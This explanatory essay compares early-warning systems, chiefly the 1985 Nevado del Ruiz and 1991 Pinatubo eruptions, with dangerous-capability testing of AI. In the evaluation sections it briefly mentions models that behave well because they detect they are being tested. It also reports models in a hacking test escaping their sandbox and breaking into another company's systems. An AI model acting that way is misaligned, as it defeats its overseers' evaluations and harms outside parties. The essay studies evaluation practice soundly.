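# Early warning of volcanic eruptions, epidemics and nuclear tests, and what it teaches about testing AI for dangerous capabilities

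## What early warning requires, and what AI capability tests do

An early-warning system detects a coming danger, assesses it, tells the people at risk and leads to protective action. States run such systems for storms, floods, tsunamis and volcanic eruptions, health agencies run them for epidemics, and a worldwide network of sensors detects nuclear explosions. In recent years researchers and companies have used the same phrase for tests of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. Whether the phrase fits depends on what a warning system has to do, which the older fields have had decades to work out.

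### The four parts of a warning system

The standard definition of an *early warning system*, from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), has four parts. Knowledge of the risk comes from collecting data on what could happen, where, and to whom. Monitoring means detecting a hazard and forecasting its likely consequences. Communication means that an official source sends out warnings that are timely, accurate and clear enough to act on. Capacity to act means that people at every level are ready to respond. *AI for Climate Finance* (Vaghefi, Hachcham and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of what money for each part buys, including radars and forecasting models for monitoring, sirens and text messages for communication, and shelters and contingency plans for capacity to act.

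UNDRR cautions in its definition that a failure in one part could cause the whole system to fail. A correct forecast helps nobody if it never reaches the people at risk, or if they have no way to leave. If each of the four parts works 90% of the time and failures are independent, all four work together only about 66% of the time.

When a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula in July 2025, every step of the early warning process worked. According to Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026), the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent its first messages within 10 minutes, and Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people. In Ecuador's Galápagos Islands, authorities moved more than 2,300 people out of high-risk areas hours before waves of about 1.3 metres arrived.

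The warning chain broke in Nepal in August 2026. *Analysis-Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks* (Jessop, Aquino and Sharma, 2026) describes an avalanche of rock and ice, and a flood, that left thousands of people dead, injured or missing. The country had warning systems for monsoon floods, but this torrent came from a collapsing glacier and was so large and fast that it swept many people away before they could send the data that would have triggered a warning. People further up the valley saved some lives by telephoning those below, and one headmaster, Rajendra Dawadi, got 900 pupils out of his school without any official alert. So when one link in the chain fails, an improvised substitute can still save some people if it comes in time.

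Jessop and colleagues report, from a draft UN study, that 136 countries have some warning capacity but only 64 have capability in all four parts of a warning system. The last part, acting on the warning, is often the weak one. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, fewer than half of the people who received a warning could act on it, compared with three-quarters in upper-middle-income countries. Tupper and Fearnley, in *Disaster early-warning systems are ‘doomed to fail’*, blame structural gaps and argue that scientists, governments, companies and the public can close them only by working together.

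Disaster mortality is 6.1 times lower in countries with substantial to comprehensive early warning systems than in those with limited to moderate ones, according to UN figures reported by Global Issues. A year earlier the ratio was nearly six, according to the World Meteorological Organization's summary *Early warning systems reach new heights, but critical gaps jeopardize global progress*. This suggests that complete systems save lives, but countries with good warning systems probably also tend to have sturdier buildings and better hospitals, so we can't attribute the whole difference to warnings.

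### Hits, misses, false alarms and lead time

A hit is a usable warning followed by the harmful event it warned of. A miss is a harmful event with no usable warning before it. A false alarm is a warning that isn't followed by a harmful event of the kind it warned of. The fourth outcome, no warning and no harmful event, is by far the most common, but nobody notices it.

Lead time is the time between a usable warning and either the harm or the last moment at which action still helps. Below Peru's glacial lakes, the authorities have 15 to 20 minutes to evacuate people once a flow of debris begins, a glacier researcher said in the report by Jessop and colleagues. A warning that takes half an hour to clear for release would count as a miss there, even if it were accurate. With more time, people can protect property as well as themselves. Vaghefi and colleagues cite studies in which 24 hours' notice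 cuts damage by 30%.

Earlier warnings are usually less certain. A precursor is a measurable sign that may come before the event, and it tends to be fainter and more ambiguous the earlier it appears. The people who run a warning system can react to faint signs and accept more false alarms, or wait for clear signs and accept more missed events and shorter notice. Better instruments reduce this tradeoff but don't eliminate it.

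False alarms are also far more common than intuition suggests when the event is rare. Suppose that an observatory watches a hundred towns, each beside its own volcano, for a thousand weeks, or about nineteen years. In any week, each volcano has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a dangerous eruption. The detector fires before 99% of eruptions, and it also fires in 1% of the weeks when no eruption is coming. Over the 100,000 town-weeks, the expected counts are these:

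| | Eruption | No eruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 (hits) | 999 (false alarms) | 1,098 |
| No alarm | 1 (miss) | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are right, or about 9%. Quiet weeks outnumber eruptions by 999 to 1, so a 1% error rate in the quiet weeks yields ten times as many alarms as the eruptions do. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, the base rate being how common the event is to begin with. Written as a formula (Bayes' theorem), the chance of an eruption given an alarm is

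(0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09.

The alarm is still worth having, because when it sounds, the chance of an eruption rises from 0.1% to 9%. Catching the one missed eruption would barely change that 9%, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% of quiet weeks to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. Adding a second detector of the same quality does more, if the two don't err for the same reasons. When both fire, the chance of an eruption is about 91%. This is one reason to monitor earthquakes, gas and ground swelling together.

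When the event is more common, with a one in two chance beforehand, the same detector is right in 99% of its alarms. The reliability of an AI test therefore also depends on which event it is supposed to detect. The chance that a new system has a given ability may be close to one in two, in which case a good test will seldom be wrong about it. Severe harm within the following year may be much less likely, so a test can be right about the ability and still predict the harm poorly.

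### When an uncertain warning justifies action

Should a town evacuate on a 9% chance? Forecasters have a simple guide for such choices, the cost-loss rule. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avoid if the event came, and p the probability of the event. Acting costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, which is pL on average. Acting is therefore the cheaper course when pL is greater than C, or, put another way, when

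p > C / L.

A long run of false alarms doesn't prove that anyone decided badly. Suppose an evacuation costs a town $2 million and would avoid a loss of $100 million. Evacuating is then worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 2% (2 / 100). An alarm means a 9% chance, so the town should leave. Over the nineteen years, an average town would evacuate eleven times, ten of them for nothing, and would spend about $22 million to avoid one loss of about $100 million. If each evacuation cost $12 million instead, the threshold would be 12% and the town would do better to stay, because eleven evacuations would cost $132 million.

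The rule requires an estimate of p, and a volcano with two recorded eruptions provides little data for one. It also requires C and L to be on the same scale, which means putting a price on lives. Finally, it assumes that the action will work in time. If only half of the people can get out, the avoidable loss falls to $50 million and the threshold doubles to 4%.

The rule also depends on assumptions about the people involved. It assumes that whoever bears the burden of acting also avoids the loss, but a mayor may be blamed for a needless evacuation, while other people may die if a necessary one is not ordered. The rule is based only on averages, so a community that could not recover from the loss has reason to act at a lower probability than the rule sets. It also treats each decision separately. If residents who evacuated for nothing are slower to leave the next time, a false alarm does harm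 beyond the money spent on the evacuation.

### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could enable severe harm. It starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause which harm and how. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, uses the image of a ladder and a gate. The ladder is what an actor already has, such as money, expertise, materials and access, and AI may add rungs to it. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor. An AI system can explain how to enrich uranium but can't supply the centrifuges, so it may matter little to a novice and a great deal to a state with a half-built programme. Testers look for the bottleneck, the thing that stops the actor today and that the AI might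 remove. For a criminal gang that wants to shut down a hospital's computers, the bottleneck could be that no one in the gang knows how to move through a network undetected.

Testers cannot try the system on a real hospital, so they build proxy tasks. They might set up a practice network with weaknesses in it, or ask about laboratory procedures instead of having the system do laboratory work. These tasks can overstate or understate how dangerous the system is. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that a task precise enough for a standard test is also precise enough for developers to train on, so a system may score well without having the underlying ability. It may also score badly because it got stuck on something irrelevant, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors.

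The next step is elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance the system is capable of. Testers rephrase the instructions, supply tools, allow more time or money, and sometimes train the system further on suitable examples. Weak elicitation can cause testers to miss a capability, since a failure may only mean that they did not find the right approach. For example, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step could raise its performance significantly.

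The score may be the share of tasks solved, the furthest stage reached in the practice network, or the difference between what people achieve with the system and without it. An average success rate can understate the danger. A system that succeeds in 5% of its attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, and one success is enough for an attacker who can retry cheaply and unnoticed. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want testers at the frontier to look for the upper bound of what a system can do, and to report the success rate as well where feasible.

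The testers compare the score with a capability threshold, a preset level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Several large developers have published schemes of this kind. Setting the threshold involves the same trade-off that a volcano observatory faces, since a low threshold produces false alarms and a high one produces misses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar point about the threshold for deciding which companies and systems must undergo an audit, noting that some parties are more concerned about needless audits and others about dangerous systems that escape scrutiny.

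*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) comes closest to the cost-loss rule. It derives thresholds for misuse from expected harm, which combines the probability of harm with its size. For hacking, it arrives at a minimum threshold, though there are important uncertainties about the numbers. For biological weapons, the data are scarcer and lack a key input, experts' estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack. Nobody has estimates of p or L for these risks that are reliable enough to use in a rule like the town's evacuation rule.

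The last step is a decision, for instance to release the system, restrict it, strengthen its safeguards or stop training it. How far a test score can support such a decision is one of the open problems listed in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

### What the tests are meant to give time for

The phrase "early warning" had come into AI testing by May 2023, when Shevlane (2023) presented a framework for such tests in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, a post on the blog of the AI company Google DeepMind. The paper behind the post, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), more modestly describes weaker models "that might provide early warning signs". A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, and "extreme" means damage on the scale of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars. The paper's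 co-authors came from several universities and institutes and from the leading developers Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The paper proposes gaining lead time by testing before the dangerous model exists. A developer planning a large training run already has earlier models, and usually small experimental ones too. It tests these, tries to forecast how the planned model will perform, and repeats the tests at intervals during training. If the results look bad, it can delay or pause the run, change the training data or methods, or settle for a smaller model. Later tests help it decide whether to release the model and with what guardrails. The paper also calls for tighter security around risky models, and for reporting worrying results to other developers, outside researchers and regulators. The proposal outlines all four parts of a warning system, with the developer involved in each.

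Kapoor and colleagues see the warning time as mainly for everyone else. Many people may soon be able to do cheaply what an AI system can do today only with a large budget and some human help, and institutions can use the interval to prepare. In their own trial, an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself) built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. The whole exercise cost about $1,000, including $25 for development. The researchers told Apple four weeks before they published, because large numbers of machine-made submissions might follow.

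Communicating AI test results carries risks that have no close parallel for volcanoes. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a published result could show others that a new kind of attack is possible, and that rivals who learn they are behind might cut corners on safety to catch up. The tests themselves can also do damage. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

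Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that their tests could miss dangers. Testers may not have thought of how the harm would come about. A model might behave well because it can tell it is being tested. Too much faith in a good result could lead a company to release a risky model. The limitation that most directly affects lead time is what they call emergence, in which some abilities appear only once models reach a certain size. Smaller models then show no precursor, and the first warning comes from tests on the large model itself, during or after training.

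## Nevado del Ruiz, 1985: a forecast that did not lead to evacuation

Nevado del Ruiz is an ice-capped volcano in the Colombian Andes, nearly 5,400 metres high. On the night of 13 November 1985, a fairly small eruption melted part of its ice, and the resulting mudflows killed most of the people in Armero, a farming town of about 29,000 that lay some 72 kilometres down the valleys. Geologists had foreseen this. A map they had drawn five weeks earlier showed mudflows covering the town.

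Two detailed accounts try to explain why there was no evacuation. Barry Voight, an American geologist who worked on the volcano after the eruption, traced a year of decisions leading up to the disaster in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (1990). He also told the story in Spanish in Red de Estudios Sociales en Prevención de Desastres en América Latina's *Desastres y Sociedad* (1996). The other account, the National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991), presents the findings of a team that visited Colombia in early 1986 and interviewed survivors and officials.

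### A year of precursors

In November 1984 climbers noticed unusually strong jets of gas in the summit crater, and people at a mountain refuge felt tremors. The region's only working seismograph broke down in February 1985. In March John Tomblin, a seismologist from the UN's disaster relief office, inspected the volcano and concluded that this activity was a typical precursor of a sizeable eruption. He recommended seismographs, a hazard map and an evacuation plan.

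Little happened for months. Minard Hall, a volcanologist from Ecuador, visited in May and found no monitoring. In June Colombia's delegate to UNESCO wrote that the organisation could supply volcanologists and instruments if the government formally asked for them, but according to Voight the letter did not resurface for almost two months. The US Geological Survey (USGS) sent seismograph parts but no experts. *Nevado del Ruiz eruption triggers deadly lahars* (Augliere, 2016) quotes a note in which a USGS official wrote that "we can spare no one" from the observatories in Hawaii and the Cascades.

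A Swiss team got a small seismic network running in July. It recorded on drums of smoked paper, which someone had to change by hand every day. INGEOMINAS, the national geology and mining institute, ran some of the instruments, and a volunteer risk committee in the nearby city of Manizales ran others. The two groups did not pool their data, and INGEOMINAS had to send its recordings to Bogotá for interpretation. The scientists could therefore study the volcano's activity only a day after it happened.

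On 11 September a steam explosion lasting about seven hours dropped ash on Manizales and sent debris 27 kilometres down the Azufrado, one of the rivers that lead towards Armero. The explosion prompted the government to set up a national emergency committee within a week, and on 7 October INGEOMINAS produced a preliminary hazard map.

Both this map and a revised version in November showed that Armero would be completely inundated if the volcano erupted, according to the National Research Council's chapter *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*. INGEOMINAS put the chance of catastrophic mudflows in an eruption at 100%, but it was much less sure that the volcano would erupt. It pointed out that earthquakes like those at Ruiz had accompanied large eruptions about 25% of the time worldwide. Neither figure was on the map itself. The catalogue entry for *Mapa preliminar de riesgos volcánicos potenciales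 del Nevado del Ruiz* (Cepeda, James and colleagues, 1985) lists no probabilities or eruption scenarios. Government officials criticised the map as too alarmist, though the newspaper *El Espectador* printed a simplified version on its front page.

A mudflow had also run down the same valley in 1845, killing about 1,000 people and crossing the ground where Armero later stood. The Colombian naturalist Joaquín Acosta wrote in 1850 that he was astonished that villagers living on the hardened mud of earlier flows had never suspected how their land had formed. Tomblin noted in October 1985 that about 20,000 people lived in the area devastated in 1845.

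### The afternoon and evening of 13 November

On 12 November geologists climbed to the crater to sample gas and saw no clear sign of an imminent eruption. Another steam explosion occurred at 3:06 the next afternoon. Within about an hour the news reached the regional director of Civil Defence in Ibagué, the capital of Tolima, the department that includes Armero. The regional head of INGEOMINAS told him that the threat was serious and that he should prepare for evacuation.

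Ash began to fall on Armero at about 5 p.m. At the same time, Tolima's emergency committee held a scheduled meeting in Ibagué and asked the police and the Red Cross to alert their posts along the rivers. The posts were to sound the alarm "if necessary", Voight reports, so people in the towns had to decide whether it was. The committee then turned to its agenda, which included preparing for a conference two days later, where it would review the mayors' evacuation plans.

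In Armero, the local radio station and the parish priest urged people to stay calm. A violent storm arrived at about 7 p.m. and repeatedly cut the electricity. At about 7:30 the Red Cross heard that the ash had stopped falling and conditions were returning to normal. The National Research Council also records a claim that the Red Cross in Ibagué ordered an evacuation at about that time. The Council's team could not confirm all the reported alerts and heard of no systematic effort to warn residents.

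### From melted ice to mudflow

The main eruption began at 9:08 p.m. and threw out about 35 million tonnes of ash and pumice. *Eruption of the Nevado del Ruiz Volcano, Colombia, On 13 November 1985* (Naranjo, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 1986) classes it as a small Plinian eruption, meaning one that sends up a tall column of ash. Pyroclastic flows, fast-moving mixtures of hot gas, ash and rock, swept across the summit ice.

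These flows melted about a tenth of the volcano's ice, according to the USGS page *Deadly Lahars from Nevado del Ruiz, Colombia*. They cut channels up to 100 metres wide into the ice cap and churned hot rock and snow together. Hot rock that only lands on snow transfers its heat too slowly to start a large mudflow. Meltwater and debris then poured into all six main river valleys.

Volcanic mudflows, or lahars, grow as they travel because they pick up soil, rock and more water from the valley floor. Some of those at Ruiz reached four times their initial volume. Voight estimates that they left about 60 million cubic metres of deposits, including about 20 million cubic metres of water. Steep canyons kept the flows deep and fast until they reached the plain where Armero stood.

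The lahar's travel time determined the lead time. Voight estimates its average speed at about 10 metres per second, which means it would take two hours to travel 72 kilometres. Survivors' accounts collected by USGS imply that it took slightly longer. Cold water from a lake upstream reached the town at 11:25, and the main lahar followed at 11:35, nearly two and a half hours after the eruption began. Many residents could have walked to high ground in less than half an hour.

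Two observers at a seismograph nine kilometres from the crater heard the explosions and radioed Manizales. Between 9:30 and 10:30 the governor of Caldas, the neighbouring department, broadcast a red alert on commercial radio. At about 9:45 Civil Defence officials in the town of Murillo told the regional director in Ibagué that Ruiz had erupted. He tried to radio Armero an order to evacuate but couldn't get through. At about 10:30 he overheard people in other towns telling Armero to evacuate.

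The main lahar was two to five metres deep in the town and destroyed most buildings within 10 to 20 minutes. Many survivors were asleep until they heard their neighbours running and shouting.

Voight and USGS both give the usual death toll of about 23,000. The National Research Council cites estimates of 20,000 to 24,000 deaths in Armero alone, plus up to 1,800 near Chinchiná, on the other side of the volcano. Some later accounts give higher totals. USGS's *Lessons Learned from the Armero, Colombia Tragedy* (2009), for example, gives more than 25,000.

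### Where the chain broke

Better monitoring might have helped, but probably less than expected. The seismic energy released before 13 November was only slightly above the background level, whereas it had risen sharply before the September explosion. Some experts thought the tremors after the afternoon explosion could have justified a warning at very short notice. But Voight argues that the weak seismic network did not cause the disaster, because the two observers with a radio detected the eruption early enough that many lives could have been saved.

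The hazard map was right about Armero but came very late. Tomblin had asked for one in March, but INGEOMINAS did not produce it until October, which left local officials five weeks to turn it into a working plan. Armero's government drew up evacuation plans, but few residents had seen them. Civil Defence volunteers toured the threatened towns without detailed information about lahars. Tolima's public leaflet advised people to stay high in the hills if a mudflow came, but it also covered ash, gas, explosions and burning rock.

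Voight believed that the national and local authorities had enough information to act and consciously chose to wait until the danger was certain. Waiting was safe only if the town could be evacuated quickly. On 11 November INGEOMINAS maintained that Armero could be evacuated safely in two hours. The newspaper *El Tiempo* printed this statement on the 14th, after the lahar had destroyed the town. If the evacuation took two hours and the lahar took less than two and a half, officials had under half an hour to detect the eruption, agree on an order and get it to 29,000 people at night. Running to the nearest hill would have taken less time, but residents needed to know that they should do so.

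Accounts differ on whether radio warnings reached Armero. Augliere, drawing on an interview with the USGS geologist Jeffrey Marso, reports that power cuts left the scientists unable to alert the town. Voight finds that communications worked fairly well overall because they used several independent channels. By about 5 p.m. the police, the Red Cross and Civil Defence in Armero had each received the committee's alert. The Red Cross office there was still in radio contact with Ibagué when the mud cut it off, as the National Research Council also reports. Voight's account fits this evidence better. Some attempts to reach the town failed, but enough messages reached the officials there, who passed hardly any of them on to residents.

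Neither Voight nor the council's team found evidence that residents ever received an official order to leave. Some people the team interviewed said that the mayor, Ramón Antonio Rodríguez, was on his amateur radio, saying he did not think there was much danger, when the mud swept him away. Others recalled that he had expected the mud to move slowly and leave plenty of time to act. In *Colombia marks 40 years since deadliest volcano eruption in a century*, Pannell (2025) describes him more favorably. Pannell writes that Rodríguez had repeatedly asked the governor of Tolima to deal with a natural dam above the town, and that he refused to leave on the last night because he wanted to help others escape.

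The story of the dam is at least partly consistent with Voight's chronology. In September the mayor asked for an evacuation because a landslide had blocked the river, and INGEOMINAS judged that the dam was unlikely to break under normal conditions. After that answer he may have been less inclined to order an evacuation on his own authority. The dam made little difference to the outcome. The lake behind it held about 250,000 cubic metres of water, far less than the lahar, and produced only the shallow first flood.

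### The cost of waiting for certainty

Voight judged that the government "was not willing to bear the economic or political costs" of an early evacuation or a false alarm, and he therefore calls the catastrophe a calculated risk. The government was short of money and would have had to support the evacuees for an unknown length of time. Officials also had to consider looting, guerrillas who might exploit the disorder, and residents who might refuse to abandon their livelihoods.

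Under the cost-loss rule (act when p > C / L), waiting for certainty makes sense only if an evacuation costs as much as the disaster. Suppose moving everyone out for several months had cost $1,000 per resident, or $29 million in all. If the chance of a lahar that would kill 20,000 people was 25%, the evacuation would have saved 5,000 lives on average, at under $6,000 each. INGEOMINAS's 25% had no time limit, so the chance during those months was presumably lower. But even at 2.5%, the cost would have been about $58,000 per life saved.

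On the evening of the 13th, the comparison favored evacuation even more strongly, because a false alarm would have meant one wet night in the hills for the town's residents. A 1% chance of 20,000 deaths is 200 deaths on average, which is far worse than a night's discomfort.

The calculation assumes that people would have left when told to. The National Research Council doubted this and concluded that advice to leave home in darkness and rain, for a fairly unspecified reason, would not have been effective. This is a serious reason not to rely on a last-minute order, but a weaker reason not to give one. If only one in ten of those who died had followed the order, about 2,000 more people would have lived.

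Since the rule favours evacuation over such a wide range of numbers, the officials' reluctance probably had more to do with who would be blamed for a false alarm.

The National Research Council concludes that INGEOMINAS, Civil Defence, the Red Cross and the regional committee recognised the risk well beforehand, but that Congress and the officials in Armero did not recognise how great it was. Some members of Congress feared that people would panic if they heard the truth, though the council's team found no sign that the information campaign had frightened anyone. The council mainly recommends better public education, with warnings that tell people what the hazard is and what to do. USGS, however, describes the information that officials received from scientists as often contradictory and vague.

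Voight's account better explains the months before the eruption. The agencies that understood the danger still left the alarm to be sounded "if necessary", so more knowledge alone would not have produced an early evacuation. Someone also had to decide in advance how much uncertainty they would accept. The council's explanation is stronger for the last two hours, when education would have helped because a mayor who understood how fast a lahar moves would have had strong reason to send people uphill.

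### What changed afterwards

About 90% of the ice was still on the volcano, so another eruption could have been just as deadly. By the end of November 1985 scientists had six seismic stations sending data by radio, and a permanent observatory in Manizales soon had a direct telephone line to the president's office. Civil Defence and the Red Cross handed out thousands of leaflets, and towns appointed siren keepers for each neighbourhood.

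The new system failed its first real test. When Ruiz erupted again on 4 January 1986, the warning took three hours to reach the public, according to the National Research Council, although a lahar could have reached some communities in 30 to 45 minutes. The warning had to pass from the observatory through the president, a national committee, Civil Defence, the governor, the mayors and the police before anyone sounded a siren. Few people left, but this eruption was too small to produce dangerous lahars.

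In 1989 Colombia created a national system for disaster prevention and response, with risk reduction as an explicit goal, according to PreventionWeb's *Colombia*. Scientists told local people to evacuate before Ruiz erupted again that year, and nobody died, according to Flórez and Garzón. In 2008 more than 4,000 people left the town of Belalcázar when another ice-capped volcano, Nevado del Huila, erupted. A lahar swept through the town less than an hour later and killed no one, Augliere reports.

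The disaster also led USGS and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance to found the Volcano Disaster Assistance Program in 1986. The program keeps experts and monitoring equipment ready to send to countries that ask for help. A few scientists had already wanted such a team but could not pay for it, and Marso recalls that "Ruiz made it easier". In 1991 the team helped Philippine scientists forecast the eruption of Pinatubo.

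In *Has Trump's downsizing hit the volcano warning program?*, Doyle (2025) reported in February 2025 that the programme had come to depend on an agreement with the US Agency for International Development, and that the Trump administration's cuts to that agency had cast doubt on the programme's future. In July, the Congressional Research Service (2025) still listed the programme among those that USGS supports.

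## Pinatubo, 1991: a warning that moved people in time

Mount Pinatubo, on the Philippine island of Luzon, had been quiet for about 500 years before 1991. Its eruption on 15 June that year was the world's largest in more than half a century, according to Wolfe and Hoblitt's *Overview of the Eruptions*. About a million people lived in the surrounding region, including some 20,000 Aetas, an indigenous people with villages on the volcano. In the ten weeks between the first steam explosions and the main eruption, more than 60,000 people moved out of danger.

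The scientists who gave the warning came from the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS), directed by Raymundo Punongbayan, and from the USGS disaster assistance programme. They were thinking of Nevado del Ruiz. Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues write in *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings* that they were determined not to let another correct assessment go unheeded.

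### Finding out what was causing the earthquakes

On 2 April a line of vents 1.5 kilometres long exploded on the volcano's north flank and dusted nearby villages with ash. PHIVOLCS had no instruments there and learned of the explosions the next day from Sister Emma Fondevilla, a missionary who worked with the Aetas. In August 1990, after a large earthquake, she had also reported rumbling and cracked ground, but PHIVOLCS told local officials that the cause was not volcanic.

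This time PHIVOLCS set up a portable seismograph, which recorded more than 200 small earthquakes in its first 24 hours. Nobody knew what they meant, but on 7 April the institute recommended that everyone within 10 kilometres of the summit leave. About 5,000 Aetas moved to camps.

A three-person USGS team arrived on 23 April and set up an observatory with PHIVOLCS at Clark Air Base, an American base east of the volcano. By 13 May they had seven seismometers sending data by radio. The earthquakes had three plausible causes. Movement on an ordinary fault would release little or no sulphur dioxide, and the earthquakes might be centred away from the volcano. Heated groundwater would also release little of the gas, and its earthquakes would all be shallow. Rising magma, or molten rock, could cause earthquakes at various depths and might not release much gas at first.

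The earthquakes alone did not show what was causing the unrest. Most came from a cluster about five kilometres northwest of the summit, which was too deep for groundwater to be the cause, but a fault could have produced them. The gas readings were more helpful. Sulphur dioxide absorbs ultraviolet light, so an instrument flown under the plume can measure how much of the gas is overhead. Combining that measurement with the plume's width and speed gives the daily output. The team couldn't borrow a light plane, so it took its first readings from a military helicopter.

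*Monitoring Sulfur Dioxide Emission at Mount Pinatubo*, by Daag, Tubianosa and colleagues, reports that the volcano emitted about 500 tonnes of the gas on 13 May, enough to show that magma was involved. By 28 May the daily output was about 5,000 tonnes, and the team inferred that the magma was rising. The scientists later realised that groundwater might have been absorbing the gas and then boiling away, which would also have made the readings climb.

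Having both earthquake and gas data proved important. On 19 May an overseas colleague who had analysed only the early earthquake recordings advised by fax that the swarm was "not very dangerous". Punongbayan and colleagues set this advice aside because of the gas readings. They note that Filipinos often defer to foreign experts, so the advice could have been disastrous without other data.

Gas output then fell to 260 tonnes a day by 5 June. This might have meant that the magma had stalled, but shallow earthquakes were increasing beneath the summit. The team concluded that the top of the magma had probably sealed the cracks through which gas had been escaping, so pressure could be building. On 10 June the output went off the scale, at more than 13,000 tonnes a day. Individual readings could be wrong by 50 to 100% in light winds, but these swings were much larger.

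### Dating old eruptions and mapping the worst case

The team could not tell from the gas how large an eruption would be. Daag and colleagues point out that other volcanoes, including Ruiz and Etna, had emitted 5,000 tonnes a day and no large explosive eruption had followed. The best evidence on size came from the deposits of earlier eruptions.

In April geologists had only three radiocarbon dates for Pinatubo's young deposits. They collected charcoal from old pyroclastic flows and sent it by air to a USGS laboratory in Virginia, which returned rough dates within a week of delivery. Punongbayan and colleagues took the dates to mean that eruptions came every 500 to 1,000 years. Wolfe and Hoblitt describe longer gaps, with the last three major eruptions about 500, 3,000 and 5,500 years ago. Either pattern made another eruption plausible, and all the earlier eruptions the geologists could recognise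 had been big. In May they often told officials that they didn't know whether or when Pinatubo would erupt, but that any eruption would almost certainly be serious.

The hazard map they issued on 23 May followed from this. The geologists treated nearly all the fresh-looking deposits as the product of one worst-case eruption, rather than mapping each past eruption separately, and added a buffer of one to two kilometres around the known reach of pyroclastic flows. The map also showed where ash might fall and which rivers might carry lahars. The team worried that this composite might overstate the danger, but had no evidence that the next eruption would be smaller than usual.

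Clark Air Base lay at the edge of the pyroclastic-flow zone. On 17 May the scientists had shown its commanders a probability tree, a diagram for multiplying the chances of successive events. It gave about a 3% chance that pyroclastic flows would reach the base, though the estimate could have been wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The commanders considered even 3% unacceptable.

On 15 June the pyroclastic flows covered almost exactly the area marked on the map. The map was accurate partly by luck, since later fieldwork showed that some prehistoric eruptions had been several times larger. Protecting people from the largest would have required a buffer of five to ten kilometres.

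### The five-level warning scheme

PHIVOLCS introduced a numbered scale on 13 May so that officials could prepare a response for each level. The original version, slightly shortened, was as follows:

| Level | What scientists observe | Stated meaning | Date raised in 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-level earthquakes or other unrest | No eruption imminent | Not used before the eruption |
| 2 | Moderate unrest, with evidence of magma | Could eventually lead to an eruption | 13 May |
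| 3 | High and increasing unrest, with faster ground deformation and stronger steam and gas emission | Eruption possible within 2 weeks if the trend continues | 5 June |
| 4 | Intense unrest, with continuous tremor or many low-frequency earthquakes | Eruption possible within 24 hours | 7 June |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | Eruption in progress | 9 June |

The scheme also required a waiting period before lowering the alert. Earthquakes sometimes die down just before an eruption, so Level 4 had to stay in force for a week after activity decreased, and Level 3 for 72 hours.

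"Possible within 2 weeks" meant that scientists could no longer assure people that an eruption was at least two weeks away. Many reporters and residents at first took it as a prediction that the volcano would erupt in exactly two weeks. Ewert, Lockhart and colleagues report in *Ground Deformation Prior to the 1991 Eruptions of Mount Pinatubo* that the alert was raised to Level 4 after earthquakes and the tilt of the ground suggested that magma was at or near the surface. The next morning observers found a small dome of lava. When 24 hours passed without an explosion, journalists and others complained that the "prediction" had been wrong.

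The evacuation zone grew along with the alert level, though no fixed rule linked the two:

| Date | Alert level | Recommended radius | People who had moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Scale not yet in use | 10 km | About 5,000 |
| 5 June | 3 | 10 km | About 10,000 more moves, some by people who had left before and gone home |
| 7 June | 4 | 20 km on the west side | No separate count |
| 9 June | 5 | 20 km on all sides | About 25,000 in total |
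| 10 June | 5 | 20 km | A further 14,500 from Clark Air Base |
| 14 June | 5 | 30 km | 45,000 to 50,000 in camps, plus the 14,500 from Clark |
| 15 June | 5 | 40 km | No reliable count |

PHIVOLCS used circular zones even though it had a more precise map. A regional civil defence director had advised that a circle drawn with a pencil on a string would be the easiest zone to understand. Officials could also enlarge a circle quickly. But the circles led some people to flee unnecessarily and take up transport that others in greater danger needed.

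### The alert of 9 June

On 9 June observers west of the volcano reported a pyroclastic flow, and PHIVOLCS raised the alert to Level 5. The observers had actually seen less dangerous ash clouds, which Sabit, Pigtain and de la Cruz describe in *The West-Side Story* as dense enough to flow slowly down the slopes. The first large explosion did not come until 12 June.

The alert was premature, since the eruption it warned of came later, though Live Science's *Pinatubo Flashback, June 9, 1991* calls it a false alarm. It was also literally correct, because lava was already emerging and the scale defined Level 5 simply as "eruption in progress". The scientists had meant a large explosive eruption but hadn't written that in the definition.

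The mistake helped because more Aeta villages evacuated, and officials moved one camp farther away after learning that pyroclastic flows could reach it. Punongbayan and colleagues think the alert was important in convincing people to leave before the large eruptions. But the observation was still not a good basis for the decision, because if the magma had stalled on 10 June, the same alert would have been a damaging false alarm based on a misidentified cloud.

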